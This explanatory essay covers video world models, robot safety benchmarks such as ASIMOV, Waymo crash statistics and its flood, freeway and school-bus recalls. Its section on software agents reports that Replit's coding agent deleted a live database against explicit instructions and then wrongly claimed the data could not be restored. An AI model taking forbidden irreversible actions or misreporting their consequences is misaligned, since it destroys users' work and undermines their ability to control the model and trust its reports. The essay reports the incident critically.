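In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a wrong-way truck blocking the road, and an elephant. The company says the model can simulate situations that its fleet has never observed, whereas most simulation models in the industry learn only from the driving data their owners have collected.

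Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for example to test whether it could have safely kept going where it yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or snow on a street lined with palm trees. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

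Waymo presented the model as a simulator for preparing and testing its driving software, not as a planner that chooses actions on the road. The demonstrations show that it can generate plausible scenes and change them on request, but the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations (The Decoder, *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*). Waymo published no evidence on whether the generated physics is right, whether its software behaves the same in a generated flood as in a real one, or how much practice in such scenes has reduced real accidents.

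Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that realistic images may conceal errors about physics and causation. For example, whether a car stalls, floats or drives through a flooded street depends on the depth of the water, which an image barely shows. If the car always gets through in the model's simulation, software trained there will learn to drive into floodwater.

The lidar readings are a harder test than the images, because web videos contain no lidar. Waymo later trained the model to convert its visual knowledge into lidar readings. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so a real flood may appear in lidar data as a gap in the road. A model trained on lidar only from dry streets would have to predict that gap without having seen an example.

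An engineer could check such guesses by holding back every recording of a rare event, asking the model to generate that event, and comparing the result with the real recordings. If the model generated a convincing hailstorm without any hail in its driving data, for example, that would be some reason to trust the tornado it generated.

Engineers using a video model don't have to write rules for how water and furniture move, as they would for a hand-built simulator, but someone still has to think to ask for a flood. The model may represent thousands of hazards that no engineer prompts it to show. Another program can propose scenes automatically, but if it learned from the same web data, it will probably omit some of the same hazards.

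### Testing robots inside a video model

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked a video model's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They took Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video model, and trained it further on recordings of robots to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given series of arm movements. A policy can then act inside the video by choosing movements based on the generated images, and the model generates the images that follow.

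The researchers first compared eight policies on five familiar tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

The researchers then created unfamiliar scenes by changing the first picture of an episode with an image editor and building a matching scene in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would do the least harm, a new background would do more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would do the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator's ranking errors were small. The largest gap in real success rate between a condition and any other it was misranked against averaged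 6 percentage points across conditions. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

An earlier DeepMind method (*Predictive Red Teaming*, 2025) also edits images to predict how well a policy will perform under changed conditions, but it only measures how unusual the edited image is and doesn't simulate the episode. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another across twelve kinds of change.

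For the safety test, Choromanski and colleagues had AI models invent scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. They kept only scenes in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone revealed the danger. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside it. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers repeated both scenes with real robots and props, and the robots did the same things.

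This is good evidence that a video model can find a dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt. But the researchers reported examples rather than a rate, so the experiment doesn't show how many real dangers the simulator misses or how many of its warnings are false. The scenes were also fairly easy to simulate, because the model had to predict where the arm would go, but not an injury or a cracked screen. People judged that touching the hand or crushing the scissors was bad.

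Choromanski and colleagues list limits that matter more for harder cases. The model has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. A model that can add objects might also remove them, and a dangerous scene would look safe if the scissors disappeared from it. The eight-second videos are also too short to show dangers that develop slowly, such as a pan left on a hot stove.

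Veo's developers removed content they considered unsafe from its training videos. This filtering makes sense for a product that generates video for the public, but if it removes footage of people getting hurt, it also removes some of the best evidence about how accidents happen.

### Injury reports and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Hospital injury reports are a written counterpart to accident footage. A national surveillance system in the United States collects about 500,000 of them a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 hospitals. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, turned such reports into questions for AI models. One question is whether it is undesirable for a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway to leave without putting up a warning sign. The resulting collection, ASIMOV, contains more than 2.3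 million instructions based on injuries.

It also includes questions about pictures. The researchers took ordinary images from robots' cameras and had a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator then made the change. The researchers compare the process to nightmares, which some psychologists think let people rehearse rare dangers.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model write rules against the undesirable actions in each scene. They assembled these rules into a "constitution" that a robot's language model reads before judging an instruction. With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time. Like the safety rule behind a shield, a constitution is something people can read and correct. But no program computes its consequences or proves that the robot will obey it.

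The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, covers physical danger in more detail. In Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues' *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the leading models of September 2025 did well at recognising dangers described in words, but less well at judging actions or videos.

| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest of four injuries | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
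| Judge whether the injury would be severe | The same scenarios | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | The same scenarios | 66% for the top models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average |
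| Point only to objects that meet the robot's physical limits | 164 images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Results are weaker for the skills that a world model needs, such as predicting what an action will do. Two of the three leading models also recognised dangers much less accurately in videos than in text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude Opus 4.1's 27% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only modestly.

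Finding the last moment to intervene amounts to finding when a doomed state begins. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. An error of 0.75 seconds matters most when the answer is late, since a robot moving at walking pace (1.5 metres per second) travels more than a metre in that time.

The last task in the table tests knowledge that hospital reports cannot supply, because people's injuries contain little information about robot grippers. In one example, the instructions described a robot that has a simple clamp for a gripper and must not lift anything that will rotate out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to hold the object. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, likewise concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised physical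 work, which needs knowledge of the field.

A small amount of targeted training helped a robotics model respect physical limits. Jindal and colleagues trained it on 200 pictures with physical limits and worked examples of the reasoning, then penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects. It broke the limits less often than any of the major models, even when those models had extra time to reason. The test pictures came from the same kind of generator as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do with images from a real robot's cameras.

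The video test has a similar weakness, because its scenes came from Veo 3, a later version of the same video model. Human reviewers made the benchmark fairer by discarding videos that broke the laws of physics, but without this screening it would have contained some impossible accidents. A robot that trains on thousands of generated accidents a day would need to remove the impossible ones automatically.

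Google DeepMind has since released newer robot models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in obeying physical limits and detecting nearby people. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help could let a model combine general knowledge of hazards with guidance from a mentor, provided that the model is uncertain when it should be.

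### Crash rates on the road

Waymo's cars are the largest public test of whether a learned system can drive safely among hazards that nobody listed in advance. In September 2026, the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

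An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found a smaller difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's total was therefore about 64 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles for its underlying rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two studies cover different mileage and may count different crashes, so 82% and 68% can both be right.

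Crash counts alone don't allow a fair comparison between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Averages can also hide local differences. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the study's overall result.

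Both comparisons measure the whole system. A Waymo car uses several kinds of sensors and much other software besides any learned model, so a low crash rate doesn't show how much simulated tornadoes or web video contributed to it.

### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

Some of Waymo's failures in 2026 involved hazards that it could already simulate. Its cars drove into floodwater three months after the company showed a generated flood. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported in May that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas. Waymo had issued a recall over the problem about two weeks earlier. The simulated floods may still have been accurate. Waymo may not have used them to train the software in those cars, or the software may have learned about deep water but failed to recognise it on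 a dark road.

A day after the flood suspension, Waymo took its cars off freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, saying its software had to improve in construction zones. Waymo then issued a recall because some cars had driven past signs for closed ramps and into the work areas beyond, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents and calls this the fleet's sixth recall.

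One passenger's account suggests that the closures were not hard to see. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Elliot Slade remembers signs, lights and cones on Highway 101. Slade says the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up, while a highway patrol car chased it.

Freeway service later resumed, but on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective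 steps Waymo took after similar incidents in May. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the other incident as a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. After the ban, Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide.

Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, listed 11 cases of vehicles entering closed lanes but no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

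None of these accounts attributes the failures to missing training data. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that a car may inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane in unusual circumstances and continue driving in it, which describes the behaviour but not its cause. The sensors may have missed the cones, the software may have wrongly predicted that the lane was open, or the planner may have ranked the closed lane above a risky merge. By November, Waymo had records of at least 13 earlier incidents, so a complete lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failures, although the later closures may have looked different.

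The school-bus recall is another case where a known hazard persisted. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop signs in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the new software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. More cars and closer attention could account for some of the later reports. Even so, recordings of a hazard, a rule against it and a software update may not be enough to solve the problem.

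### Software agents that delete data

Software agents can also take irreversible actions. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked after a query returned no data and that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin recovered the data.

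The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for an error without access to what produced it. A lack of information about the hazard is unlikely to be the cause, since programmers have written a great deal online about accidentally deleting live databases, and the agent had explicit instructions. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Like a shield, this removes the dangerous action regardless of what the agent predicts.

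In the same month, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while testing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. By Gupta's account, the agent tried and failed to create a new folder, then moved files as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's intended name, so each file replaced the one before it.

Here the agent was wrong about the current state of the disk. It could have detected the error by listing the folder's contents after the first command, much as Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. The agent had time to check because the first command destroyed nothing.

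### Accidents that have not happened yet

A record of 271 million miles is enough to measure common accidents, but it contains little information about very rare ones. The table gives the chance that a record this long would contain no disasters if the cars had a hidden flaw that caused them at a given constant average rate.

| True rate of the disaster | Expected number in 271 million miles | Chance of seeing none |
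|---|---|---|
| One per 10 million miles | 27 | Less than one in a billion |
| One per 100 million miles | 2.7 | 7% |
| One per billion miles | 0.27 | 76% |
| One per 10 billion miles | 0.03 | 97% |

The record is just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate in ordinary traffic is no higher than that of human drivers. If the cars had caused one death, the evidence would be weaker, because average human drivers would have a 21% chance of causing at most one over the same distance. A large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but it doesn't establish how often a car will do something that human drivers almost never do.

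Waymo has also changed its software several times in response to recalls, so some of the 271 million miles were driven with versions no longer in use.

Investigators can use near misses to decide where to look for problems, and engineers can use them as failure data in which nobody was hurt. Engineers can take a recording of a car entering a closed lane, move the cones and workers in simulation, and train the software on hundreds of variations. But near misses alone do not show how likely an accident is. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. If each of the 11 entries had the same independent chance of hurting somebody, that chance could still be as high as 24%.

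California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. While Waymo's driverless cars stay off the freeways, they cannot hit anyone working there, but they also collect no evidence about whether a new fix works. Waymo will have to get that evidence from simulation, closed test tracks or cars with a human ready to take over.
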